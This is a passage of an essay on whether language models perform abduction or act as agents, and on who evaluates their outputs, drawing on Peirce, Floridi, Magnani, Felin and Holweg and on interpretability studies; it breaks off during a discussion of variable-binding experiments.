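# Whether language models form hypotheses or act as agents, and who evaluates their outputs

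## What is being asked: hypotheses, agents and evaluation

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Widely used chatbots are language models with further training, and their answers often read as if a person had thought about a problem, proposed an explanation and weighed it against others. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models actually do this. Some hold that people form and test hypotheses while language models only process data by algorithm, so a person must judge whether the output is coherent and adequate. Others hold that the models reason, have beliefs and pursue goals in a meaningful sense.

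Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give a small case that contains most of the dispute. A user asks a chatbot why a car might not start on a cold morning. The answer mentions a weak battery, since cold makes it harder for a battery to deliver the current the engine needs, and then thick engine oil, which makes the engine harder to turn. It ends by naming the battery as the likeliest cause, "based on your description". (The user had described nothing except the cold.)

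Who formed the hypothesis that the battery is weak? It might be the model, the mechanics and motorists whose writing went into the training data, or the user, who read a sentence on a screen and took it up as a hypothesis. Who could test it? The user can switch on the headlights and see whether they are dim, but a chatbot that only exchanges text has no access to the car. Who decides whether the answer is good? The driver presumably does, though a mechanic or a second language model instructed to grade the reply might decide differently.

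### Hypotheses

A hypothesis is a proposed answer or explanation, held provisionally and open to test. The sentence about the battery proposes an explanation, and anyone with a voltmeter can test it. But a hypothesis in the full sense also seems to need somebody to hold it, someone who entertains it and would give it up if the headlights shone brightly. It is disputed whether a language model can hold a sentence in this way.

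Reasoning that leads from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis goes by the name of abduction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term, and Igor Douven discusses Peirce's schema for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. In substance it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

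Here C is the silence when the driver turns the key, and A is that the cold has weakened the battery. The argument is not a valid deduction. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) note in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* that it has the form of a fallacy, affirming the consequent: everything in the bag was white, these balls are white, so these balls were in the bag. The balls could have come from anywhere. But Peirce claimed only that the argument gives a reason to suspect A, which is why a test has to follow. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) applies the rest of Peirce's procedure to language models. One deduces what else should happen if the hypothesis is true (dim headlights, an engine that starts with jump leads), then checks whether it does and raises or lowers one's confidence accordingly. Peirce called this last step induction, a narrower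 use of the word than the usual one.

Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot introduce A, because A already appears in its second line, so anyone using the argument must already have thought of it. He also rejected a more modest reading, on which the schema selects which of the hypotheses already in mind deserve investigation, arguing that infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact. Douven doubts this second objection, since very few of those hypotheses would explain the fact satisfactorily. The first objection stands, and it applies to machines as much as to people, since a chatbot's reply can follow Peirce's schema without showing where A came from.

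It helps to distinguish generating hypotheses from choosing among them. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) found that research on language models had confused the two under the name "abduction". Some experimenters asked a model to write an explanation from scratch, while others asked it to pick the best from a list. They trace the confusion to Peirce, who described abduction in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one.

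Gilbert Harman named this kind of choice "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. One infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other. The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his condition that one must be able to reject all the rivals "before one is warranted in making the inference". It also gives his criteria for a better explanation, which is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and explains more. Harman did not say how to weigh these criteria against each other. The same chapter cautions that scientists do not always meet his condition. Some, on hearing of a rival explanation, reply that they had better run an experiment to control for it, so they must have drawn their conclusion before ruling the rival out.

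A well-known weakness of the rule is that it picks the best of the explanations someone has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Bas van Fraassen called the result "the best of a bad lot", a phrase that Douven takes up in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). If the car's tank is empty, comparing only the battery and the oil will lead to a false conclusion, however careful the comparison. Good selection cannot make up for poor generation, and a language model might be good at selecting explanations but bad at generating them, or the reverse.

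A related distinction in the philosophy of science is between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Reichenbach (1938) used these names in *Experience and Prediction* to contrast the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way the same thinker presents it to the public. In the usage that has since become common, discovery is arriving at a hypothesis and justification is establishing whether to accept it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, quotes a short version in which one can ask of any claim p how someone came to accept it and whether it is justified. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach drew the distinction differently. He was separating a psychologist's account of how scientists actually think from a philosopher's orderly reconstruction of that thinking, and he left the criticism of scientists' arguments outside both contexts. Discovery and justification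 need not happen in sequence, since a researcher may go back and forth between developing an idea and assessing it.

Whether a machine's output can be a hypothesis depends largely on how much the origin of an idea matters. Karl Popper, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes at length, thought the origin of an idea was a matter for psychology and irrelevant to the logic of knowledge. On his view, the battery hypothesis should be judged only by whether it survives testing, even though it came from a computer. Someone who thinks a machine's output cannot be a hypothesis because of how the machine arrived at it has to explain why origins matter here when Popper thought they did not matter elsewhere.

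### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the text so far is "The car will not start because the", and the model gives "battery" a probability of 0.55 as the next token, "engine" 0.25, "oil" 0.15 and "tank" 0.05. These numbers and those for the later tokens in the table are invented.

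| Continuation | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| battery is flat | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.220 |
| battery is dead | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.132 |
| tank is empty | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.036 |

To write the answer, a program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it always takes the most probable token, it will write "battery is flat" every time. Usually it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one answer in twenty would begin with "tank". A setting called temperature (T) controls how often it draws less probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 it squares the probabilities before rescaling, so "battery" goes from 55% to about 78% and "tank" from 5% to about 0.6%.

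The products in the table are probabilities of wordings. "Battery is flat" and "battery is dead" express the same hypothesis and split its probability between them, and neither figure is the chance that the car has a flat battery. The two kinds of probability may well rise and fall together. If the prompt had mentioned that the fuel gauge read zero, a good model would give "tank" a probability far above 0.05. But inferring a degree of belief in a hypothesis from the probability of its wording requires a separate argument.

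A language model's probabilities result from stages of training, which Millière and Buckner (2026) outline in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to make its predictions of the next token more accurate, using text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, which makes the kinds of answers people preferred more probable. Many recent models are also trained on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable. For computer code, the program can check whether the code passes its tests.

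So evaluation began long before the driver read about the battery. Training rewarded answers that human raters liked or that passed automatic checks, but neither the raters nor the checks examined this answer about the driver's car.

Many current models also generate reasoning text before the answer, which the user may not see. The model can set out a plan or try a calculation there, and whatever it has written becomes part of the text on which it bases the next token. Floridi and colleagues stress that this is the same token-by-token procedure as before. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such text can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right, so one cannot simply read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. They also argue that it is a "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training on prediction that it only predicts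 tokens, because a system's training objective does not completely describe what the system does.

### Agents

The chatbot in the example could not test its suggestion, but engineers can make such tests possible by running a language model in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a sensor, and the model generates a request to use one. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This continues until the model generates a final answer or the program reaches a step limit. With a connection to the car's electronics, such a system could request the battery voltage, receive a normal reading and go on to check the fuel level.

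In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) define AI agents, in the engineering sense, as systems that combine models with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks. They surveyed people who build such systems and found that the working ones had fairly little autonomy, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person intervened. Their data come from April to November 2025, and the proportion may have changed since.

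Philosophers use "agent" differently, to mean something that acts for goals or reasons. They disagree about the conditions for this, so whether a language model qualifies depends on the theory. A dog digging for a bone is an agent on many philosophical accounts, but no engineer would call it an AI agent. A script that has a language model rename the files in a folder one by one may be an AI agent on an engineer's definition, but that label is no reason to think the script wants the folder tidy. The loop is still relevant to the philosophical question, because a system that responds to the results of its own actions has something that a single reply lacks. But meeting the engineers' definition doesn't settle whether the system has enough to be an agent in the philosophical sense.

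### Evaluation

Evaluating an output means judging whether it is coherent and adequate, and so whether to accept, revise or reject it. An output is coherent if its parts fit with one another and with what the evaluator already accepts. It is adequate if it fits the facts and its intended purpose.

The answer about the battery is coherent because its parts agree and it matches what everyone knows about cold weather and cars. But if the tank is empty, the answer is false, and somebody or something has to check the fuel to find that out, because rereading the answer won't show it. An answer can also be true and fail its purpose. "The car will not start because the engine is not turning" may be correct, but it doesn't help the driver start it.

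People also produce coherent falsehoods, even when they use respectable methods. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Leverrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet that astronomers called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist. The second hypothesis fitted the physics of its day about as well as the first, and astronomers abandoned it only after decades of searching and, eventually, Einstein's theory of gravitation.

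The claim that evaluation must come from a human can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

It may describe current practice. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed systems in their survey relied mainly on human evaluation, with other methods, such as using one language model to grade another, in a supporting role. This is decent evidence of how companies worked in 2025, though the sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks. It is not evidence that companies had to work that way.

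It may instead be a claim about what evaluation is. On this reading, a machine's verdict is only more output until a person treats it as a verdict. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof by fixed rules, would be an instrument like a thermometer, and the people who chose the rules and who rely on the result would do the judging. Surveys and accuracy scores can neither support nor refute this claim, which needs an argument about what judging requires.

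The claim may instead be a recommendation that people keep the decision, perhaps because someone has to answer for it. One can accept this while granting that a machine would judge more accurately, just as one can want a human judge to pass sentence without thinking that judges are especially consistent. Evidence that human evaluation does harm, or that it has become a formality, would count against the recommendation.

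A view about who forms hypotheses also doesn't settle who should evaluate them. Floridi and colleagues deny that current language models perform abduction, and conclude that their answers must be checked from outside the model. The check could be human oversight or additional machinery, such as search engines and verification modules. Someone who believes that the models do form hypotheses, and even hold beliefs, could still insist that a doctor sign off on every diagnosis. A proof checker tests each step of a proof it did not produce, and hardly anyone would call it an agent.

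## The case that people form hypotheses and machines process data

Those who hold that people form hypotheses, but machines do not, disagree about what machines lack, so an objection that refutes one of their views may not refute the others. They differ, for example, over the chatbot that blamed the battery when the car would not start. Floridi and colleagues deny that it performed an abduction and say it only produced something that looked like one. The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani would probably allow that it performed an abduction, though a poor one. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who write about business strategy, care about hypotheses that do not yet have evidence. They might find this case too easy to be interesting, because everyone knows that cold is bad for batteries.

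### A stochastic core with an abductive appearance

A process is stochastic if it involves chance, like a coin toss. Floridi and colleagues hold that a language model is stochastic at its core and abductive only in appearance. Their argument begins with training. Because a model learns to predict text, asking it who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words are most likely to come next (they take the example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan). The model answers "Neil Armstrong" because so many people have written it. A model trained only on astrology would produce astrological answers in the same way.

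Floridi and colleagues next explain why the output looks reasoned. People constantly write explanations in encyclopaedias, forums and scientific papers, and these tend to go from an observation to a cause with a "because". A network that predicts such text well will reproduce the connectives, the order of the steps and the usual pairings of causes with effects. They admit that this gives a model a large stock of causal knowledge of a sort. If a user asks for a possible cause of smoke, it will answer "fire". But they say that a person infers that something is burning, while the model predicts a word and has never pushed a cup off a table to see it fall.

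Generating a hypothesis is called weak abduction, and choosing the best of several is called strong abduction. Language models appear to do both. On tests of choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a short story, they often score close to humans.

In the worked example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee, and a user asks what might have happened. The reply suggests that Bob slipped on the coffee and hit his head, or that he fainted and dropped the cup as he fell. It then favours slipping because the spill could be both the cause and the result of the fall. This looks like weak abduction (offering hypotheses) followed by strong abduction (preferring one of them). According to Floridi and colleagues, the model does not know which is correct and copies the reasoning of a human investigator. Slipping on a spill is a familiar story, but if Bob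 is diabetic and fainted, the preferred hypothesis is wrong.

The reason the reply gives for its preference is a bad one. Coffee on the floor is what one would expect if Bob slipped on it, but it is also what one would expect if he fainted with a cup in his hand. Bayes' theorem, which Floridi and colleagues use to describe the testing of hypotheses, makes the point exact:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

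P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence e (the prior), P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence (the posterior). The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that slipping has a prior of 0.8 and fainting from low blood sugar has a prior of 0.2. If the spill is equally probable under both hypotheses, these probabilities stay the same, and the preference for slipping comes entirely from the prior. A blood test would help more. If a low reading has a probability of 0.05 when Bob merely slipped and 0.95 when low blood sugar made him faint, the products are 0.04 for slipping and 0.19 for fainting, so the probability of fainting rises to about 83%.

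Floridi and colleagues say that a language model samples from the prior and has no outside feedback to work out the posterior from. But if Alice types in the low reading, a good model will very likely switch to fainting, so its answers do respond to the evidence in the prompt. A chatbot can't take the blood sample, but neither can a person who hears the riddle over the telephone, and that person might well say that Bob slipped. The example therefore shows that the model lacks access to evidence, as anybody in the same position would. It doesn't help settle whether the model makes an inference from the evidence it does have.

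The person on the telephone might also decline to guess. Floridi and colleagues call a model's tendency to offer an explanation every time, even when a sensible person would say that more information is needed, "over-abduction". They trace it to the training text, in which admissions of ignorance may be rare, and to further training that favours helpful and confident answers. The results include made-up syndromes, citations of nonexistent studies and, in one case, a made-up body part.

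Explaining too readily is a serious fault, especially in medicine, but people do it too, so it can hardly be the reason for denying that models perform abduction. Developers can train a model to decline more often, and Floridi and colleagues recommend giving models the ability to say "I do not know". They would presumably not say that a model had begun to reason once it gained this ability.

In their view, the model's role is therefore to suggest ideas and the person's is to verify them. They cite a study by Remo Pareschi in which GPT-based assistants proposed several accounts of how a crime might have happened, and investigators found some of them new and worth exploring, even if they proved wrong. They say a model's answer deserves about as much trust as an anonymous forum post.

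Models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests, which seems to count against this account. Floridi and colleagues reply that the training text may have contained many similar problems. They compare the model to a student who has seen so many worked examples that he can solve a new problem in the same format without understanding it. Their explanation can be tested, because it predicts that performance will drop when the format changes, and they cite cases in which it did. In one study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt told them to criticise. But those models are now old, and researchers have to check whether such results hold for each new one. The explanation also cannot account for success on a problem whose solution nobody had written down.

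Floridi and colleagues keep their verdict for reasoning models with hidden steps, because GPT-5.1, the current model when they wrote, still produced those steps by completing text. They add that nothing extraordinary had gone into successive GPT models apart from scale and a wider range of data. They overlook the training on checkable answers that Millière and Buckner describe, which can reinforce a series of steps that no person wrote. So imitation of human explanations can't account for everything that looks like reasoning in a modern model.

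The word "stochastic" supports the argument less than one might expect. Floridi and colleagues themselves give the example of Jones, who wears a suit if his morning coin toss comes up heads and not otherwise. His clothes look random to an onlooker, but anyone who sees the coin can predict them. Whether a system counts as stochastic therefore depends on the level at which one describes it. A network that draws its next word at random might, at another level of description, be comparing explanations. This possibility is the starting point for the reply that a training objective does not determine what a network computes. Floridi and colleagues concede that their chosen level may miss something. Salimi and colleagues call for research on the circuits inside models to find out how they represent abductive inferences. That would be better evidence than either the training objective or how the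 answers look.

### Locked and unlocked strategies

Magnani (2025), in *Abductive Intelligence, Creativity, Generative AI*, uses a much wider notion of abduction, which covers every kind of hypothetical reasoning, including reasoning with images or by unconscious skill. He readily says that machines perform abduction in this sense, but objects that they do it in a confined space.

Magnani calls the missing quality "eco-cognitive openness", the capacity to use outside resources (instruments, notes, other people, a culture) along with one's own thinking. An astronomer using a telescope has it, and so does someone who builds a model or draws a diagram to find out what they think. Magnani calls this last activity manipulative abduction, and his earlier *Human Abductive Cognition Vindicated* (2022) describes it as "thinking through doing". By acting on things, a person produces data that were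 not available before. A strategy is locked if the reasoner works within a fixed scenario, and unlocked if they can go outside it or change it.

Magnani's standard example of a locked strategy is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its move 37 astonished experts, and Magnani accepts that it was creative, but it did not change the board, the stones or the rules. A player cannot switch to chess in the middle of a game of Go, whereas a scientist who is stuck may borrow a model from another field or change the question. In his view, AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, is just as locked, because all the data it generated were more games.

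Magnani says that a human Go player's strategies are also locked, but to a lesser degree than the program's, because the player can draw on skills learned outside the game.

The 2025 paper groups language models with AlphaGo because they work from a fixed stock of text, have no senses or body, cannot alter their surroundings and need retraining before they can take in anything new. AlphaGo and a plain chatbot are both cut off from the world, but the comparison is strained because AlphaGo was also confined to one subject, while a chatbot can combine chess, medicine and plumbing in a single answer. The claim about retraining is also too strong, because a model can use a new fact in its prompt, at least for the length of the conversation.

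In 2022 Magnani also gave openness a basis in physics, drawing on a speculative quantum model in which the brain constantly exchanges energy with its environment and, unlike a laptop, cannot be switched off without severe damage. This doesn't seem to help the argument, because a river is also permanently open to its surroundings and does not form hypotheses.

Magnani concedes that much human thinking is repetitive and imitative, and resembles the "stochastic parrots" to which critics have compared language models. In his view, when models outperform people at routine tasks, this shows the limits of human intellect more than any strength or weakness of the machine. A motorist who blames the battery because that is what people say on a cold morning is following a locked strategy. Magnani still considers high-level creative abduction a human strength, "especially among the most talented". He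 therefore distinguishes a rare kind of thinking from everything else, and most of what most people do each day falls into the same category as what machines do. This position is more plausible than the claim that people form hypotheses while machines process data, but it is also much weaker.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue against the idea that a mind is a device for turning inputs into outputs. They begin with how children learn to speak. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. The largest models of early 2024 had, by their estimate, trained on 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as many. Yet children say things that nobody has ever said to them. Borrowing from Noam Chomsky, Felin and Holweg take this as a sign that the child is constructing something like a theory of the language.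 The numbers are good evidence that children and models learn differently, but weaker evidence about what a model can do once trained, since a model that needs far more data may still become fluent.

Felin and Holweg's main argument concerns what they call data-belief asymmetry, where a belief goes beyond the available evidence or against it. They argue that new knowledge often begins with such a belief, although on the usual view of rationality confidence should match the evidence, and a person whose confidence exceeds it is biased. In their account, people who hold such a belief look for evidence that nobody would otherwise have collected. They argue that prediction from past data can't lead to this search because it has no way to get beyond the data.

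Their example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that human flight was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". Otto Lilienthal, who had done more than most to make flight possible, died in 1896 after a failed flight. In 1903, some weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that the problem would take between one and ten million years to solve. But Wilbur Wright described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

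The Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had studied how much birds weigh. The brothers divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of various shapes at various angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg call this theory-based causal reasoning. People who believe something is possible work out what would cause it, use that account to decide what to change, and run experiments, which produce data that did not exist before.

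Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the example opportunistically. Many people have held a belief against the evidence and been wrong, and Felin and Holweg grant that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. The Wrights differed from the cranks largely because they tested their ideas in a wind tunnel. It is also doubtful that the brothers needed to believe more than the evidence warranted. Suppose an attempt cost $1,000 and had a 1% chance of bringing in $1 million. The attempt would return $10,000 on average, ten times its cost. Someone whose confidence matched the evidence exactly would have good reason to try, and a machine could make the same calculation.

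Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything anyone had written up to then. They say it would call Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun mistaken, because the texts opposing it vastly outnumbered Galileo's. For such a model, they say, truth depends on how often people have repeated a claim. This is too simple, since a model's output depends on the prompt. The model might well give Ptolemy's astronomy if asked for the accepted opinion, but it might give something else if asked for the best explanation of Galileo's observations. The thought experiment also sets a high standard by comparing the model with Galileo, since most professors in 1633 would have sided with Ptolemy too.

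Something like this model now exists. In the debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felin points to Ranke-4B, a set of models from the University of Zurich whose training texts stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. He regards them as an empirical test of the thought experiment. One could give such a model the scientific puzzles of its day and see whether it proposes the solutions that came later. If it did, that would count against Felin's view. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1913 than a modern model trains on.

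Felipe Csaszar, Felin's opponent in the debate, replies that people too learn only from past experience. This seems right, since the Wrights also had only past data to work from. Csaszar has in mind systems that combine language models with large-scale search, simulations, experiments and other models that generate counterarguments. He does not expect much from an executive simply asking a chatbot what to do. He cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. That shows the plans were persuasive, but not that the businesses would have succeeded. Csaszar thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a clear signal of whether a strategy worked. A program learning chess gets a clear result from each game, but a strategy may take years to fail, and even then people disagree about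 why.

### The argument from embodiment

Torres-Martínez (2024) argues in *A predictive human model of language challenges traditional views in linguistics* that speakers combine words based on hypotheses about events, and that these hypotheses come from having a body that moves and has to survive. He asked ChatGPT for ten sentences like one about a car that "silently slithered away from the curb." One of them had insects slithering, and he objects that insects have legs and crawl. He blames the model's lack of bodily experience. Yet he approves of others among the ten that the model also produced without a body, including one in which the tendrils of a fog slither away.

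### When the system can act

The arguments so far have mostly concerned machines that only produce text or play a game. Suppose an AI agent has to find out why a program gives the wrong delivery date for some orders. It proposes that the spring clock change causes the error, writes a short test with dates on either side of the change, runs it and gets correct answers. It drops that idea, proposes leap years, tries 29 February and reproduces the fault. These results came from running the code, not from training text. Experiments are needed to show how reliably agents work like this, but such a run contains a hypothesis, a prediction, a test and a revision.

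Floridi and colleagues say that language models do not check their suggestions against reality unless other systems augment them, "which only proves the point". They argue that a future model with an "abduction engine" would also support their view, because it would show that the model had needed one. They compare this to arithmetic, where developers attach calculators to language models because the models are unreliable at sums.

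This claim would be untestable if it were about machines in general. The failure of a bare model and the success of an augmented one would both be taken to support it, so neither would be evidence for it. There are precedents for this. In *Towards a Conditional Theory of Abduction as a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister (2025) recalls that people once took winning at chess or Go, or writing texts, as proof of intelligence, but each time a program succeeded, they found reasons not to call it intelligent. Some of those reasons may have been good.

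For the most part, though, Floridi and colleagues make a narrower claim. They discuss only current models that complete text, take no position on future systems, and say that genuine abduction requires augmenting the model. This claim can be tested, for instance by studying the network's circuits or by giving it problems unlike any in its training. But it applies only to the unaugmented model. It leaves open whether a model with the right additions really does perform abduction, so it is no longer a general contrast between people and machines.

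The comparison with a calculator doesn't fit the agent very well either. A calculator does the arithmetic for its user, but the software that ran the agent's tests only provided access to the facts. The language model proposed leap years, chose 29 February and ruled out the clock change. People need equipment to get at facts too. Leverrier formed a hypothesis about Neptune, even though observers needed a telescope to find it. Floridi and colleagues could still say that the agent's choice of test was another continuation of a familiar pattern, and perhaps it was. But then their argument no longer relies on the lack of verification, and depends entirely on whether continuing a pattern can be a way of reasoning.

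Magnani's own definitions make it hard to call the agent locked without qualification. He defines manipulative abduction as acting on things to obtain data that were not available before, and an agent does this when it runs a test. In 2022 he even counted Go programs as cases of it because they manipulate stones. In 2025 he expected live data to make AI systems more flexible, but insisted that they would stay locked unless someone deliberately designed them otherwise. On this view, whether a system is locked depends on its design, so one has to look at the particular system.

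The agent in the example is locked in some respects. Engineers chose its tools and somebody else set its task. It records what it finds in its text and notes, but the network's weights don't change, so the lesson may be lost by the next job. Unlike AlphaGo, it can write itself a new tool halfway through a task or look up something from another field. A junior technician with a set task and a cupboard of instruments is in a fairly similar position. Magnani could reserve the word "locked" for any system that cannot change the question it has been given, but he would probably agree that a great deal of human work would then be locked too.

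Felin and Holweg have to concede more. They say human thinking is distinctive because people intervene in the world to produce new data, but the agent does this too, though only in a limited software environment. They also maintained that a language model could add to knowledge only by a fluke, which is hard to believe now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They did say in a footnote that they were describing AI at the time, and that later systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they had in mind.

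Felin and Holweg's case holds up best on the formulation of problems. The Wrights worked out for themselves that they had to solve lift, propulsion and steering, whereas somebody told the agent which program was faulty. An agent can break a task into parts, but it is less clear that it would take up a problem everybody else had dismissed unless a person set it to do so. Felin and Holweg would say that it lacks the belief to drive it, but their own account of belief makes this hard to defend. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, they measure the strength of a belief by how likely the believer is to act on it. By that measure, an agent that spends its whole budget testing an unlikely hypothesis believes in it quite strongly. They would surely want to resist this conclusion, but they would then need to say what else belief requires.

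None of this undermines Torres-Martínez's position, because he ties hypotheses to the needs of a living thing. The agent has no body to keep alive, and a few sensors would not give it one. He anticipates new kinds of machine with goals of their own, but he denies that present models are conscious agents and calls them "performative" agents. However, if a hypothesis is simply a provisional answer open to test, it is not obvious why staying alive should matter.

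## The case that language models reason and hold beliefs

It is hasty to infer that a language model is not reasoning just because it predicts tokens, and nobody infers that a person is not thinking just because their brain fires neurons. Millière and Buckner warn against this kind of inference, known as the redescription fallacy.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, and tracking the truth helped, at least in some matters. Similarly, a system that tracks what is wrong with a car can more easily predict the next word of a repair manual.

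Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, describe a similar error, the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. This reply is too quick, because a sceptic could describe the outputs neutrally, as strings of words, and try to show that memorised passages account for them all. Millière and Buckner cite evidence against that explanation, since models produce text that does not occur in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, but it took experiments to find this out. Pointing out the fallacy therefore removes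 a bad argument against reasoning in models but leaves open whether any model reasons.

### What reasoning requires

Suppose a driver thinks that if the gauge reads zero, the tank is empty, then notes that the gauge reads zero and concludes that the tank is empty. Philosophers disagree about what has to happen in the driver for this to count as reasoning. Millière and Buckner survey their accounts, which range from very demanding to quite lenient.

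Paul Boghossian's account is the most demanding. He holds that the driver must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which he calls the taking condition. On this view, reasoning is something a whole person does when she changes her mind for reasons she appreciates. To meet the condition, a model would need to have beliefs and appreciate that some of them support others. Critics object that the condition rules out unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals. It may even rule out the driver who, on an ordinary day, glances at the gauge and pulls into a filling station without considering whether the premises justify the conclusion.

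Nicholas Shea instead looks at the computation, and distinguishes two kinds. Content-specific computations work only because of what their inputs are about. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", for example, has learned something about only those words. Non-content-specific computations follow the same procedure whatever the subject. The driver's argument has the form "if p then q; p; so q", which also works for invented words: if the wug is blick, the dax is tove; the wug is blick; so the dax is tove. A system that had merely associated gauges at zero with empty tanks could not draw that conclusion. An experimenter can therefore test which kind of computation a model uses.

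Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require more than independence from content. Their "bare inferential transition" must operate on representations built like sentences. The thought that the tank is empty, for example, must have one part for the tank and another for being empty, and other thoughts can reuse these parts. The transition must also follow a logical rule that leads from truths to truths. The thinker need not be aware of any of this. A model could in principle meet this standard, but someone would have to show that the lists of numbers inside it have sentence-like parts.

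In his own earlier work, Buckner proposed a minimum standard for inference that clever animals would meet. Under this standard, an animal can reason by comparing its situation with others it has met, using something like a mental map and rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. It doesn't need sentence-like thoughts or strict logic. A model would meet the standard if general procedures sensitive to a problem's structure guided its steps, but not if it only retrieved memorised pairs of questions and answers.

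A model's behaviour often does not show which of these standards it meets, because a correct answer may come from a general rule or from a similar example in the training text. This is a good reason to look inside the network.

### Evidence from inside the network

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer of the network. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact about the text from the activations alone. For example, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher can train a probe on the activations for many such phrases, each labeled by whether its subject is singular or plural, and then test it on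 new phrases. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information.

A network may contain information without using it. The wear on a car's tyres carries information about how far the car has travelled, but the engine doesn't use it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers also alter the activations that seem to encode, for example, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, leave the rest alone, and see what the model writes. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased this information, models got worse at choosing the right verb form, which is good evidence that the models had been using it.

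An early success of these methods was Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) recount in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Later work suggested that the model had learned many local rules of thumb rather than a single consistent method.

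Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found something closer to a general rule. They trained a small network on 450,000 short programs, each with sixteen lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a line asking for the value of one variable. To answer for z, the network has to go from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8, ignoring irrelevant lines. For the first 800 steps of training, it learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the digit in the first or second line, which was often correct because of how the researchers generated the programs, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Much later, its accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

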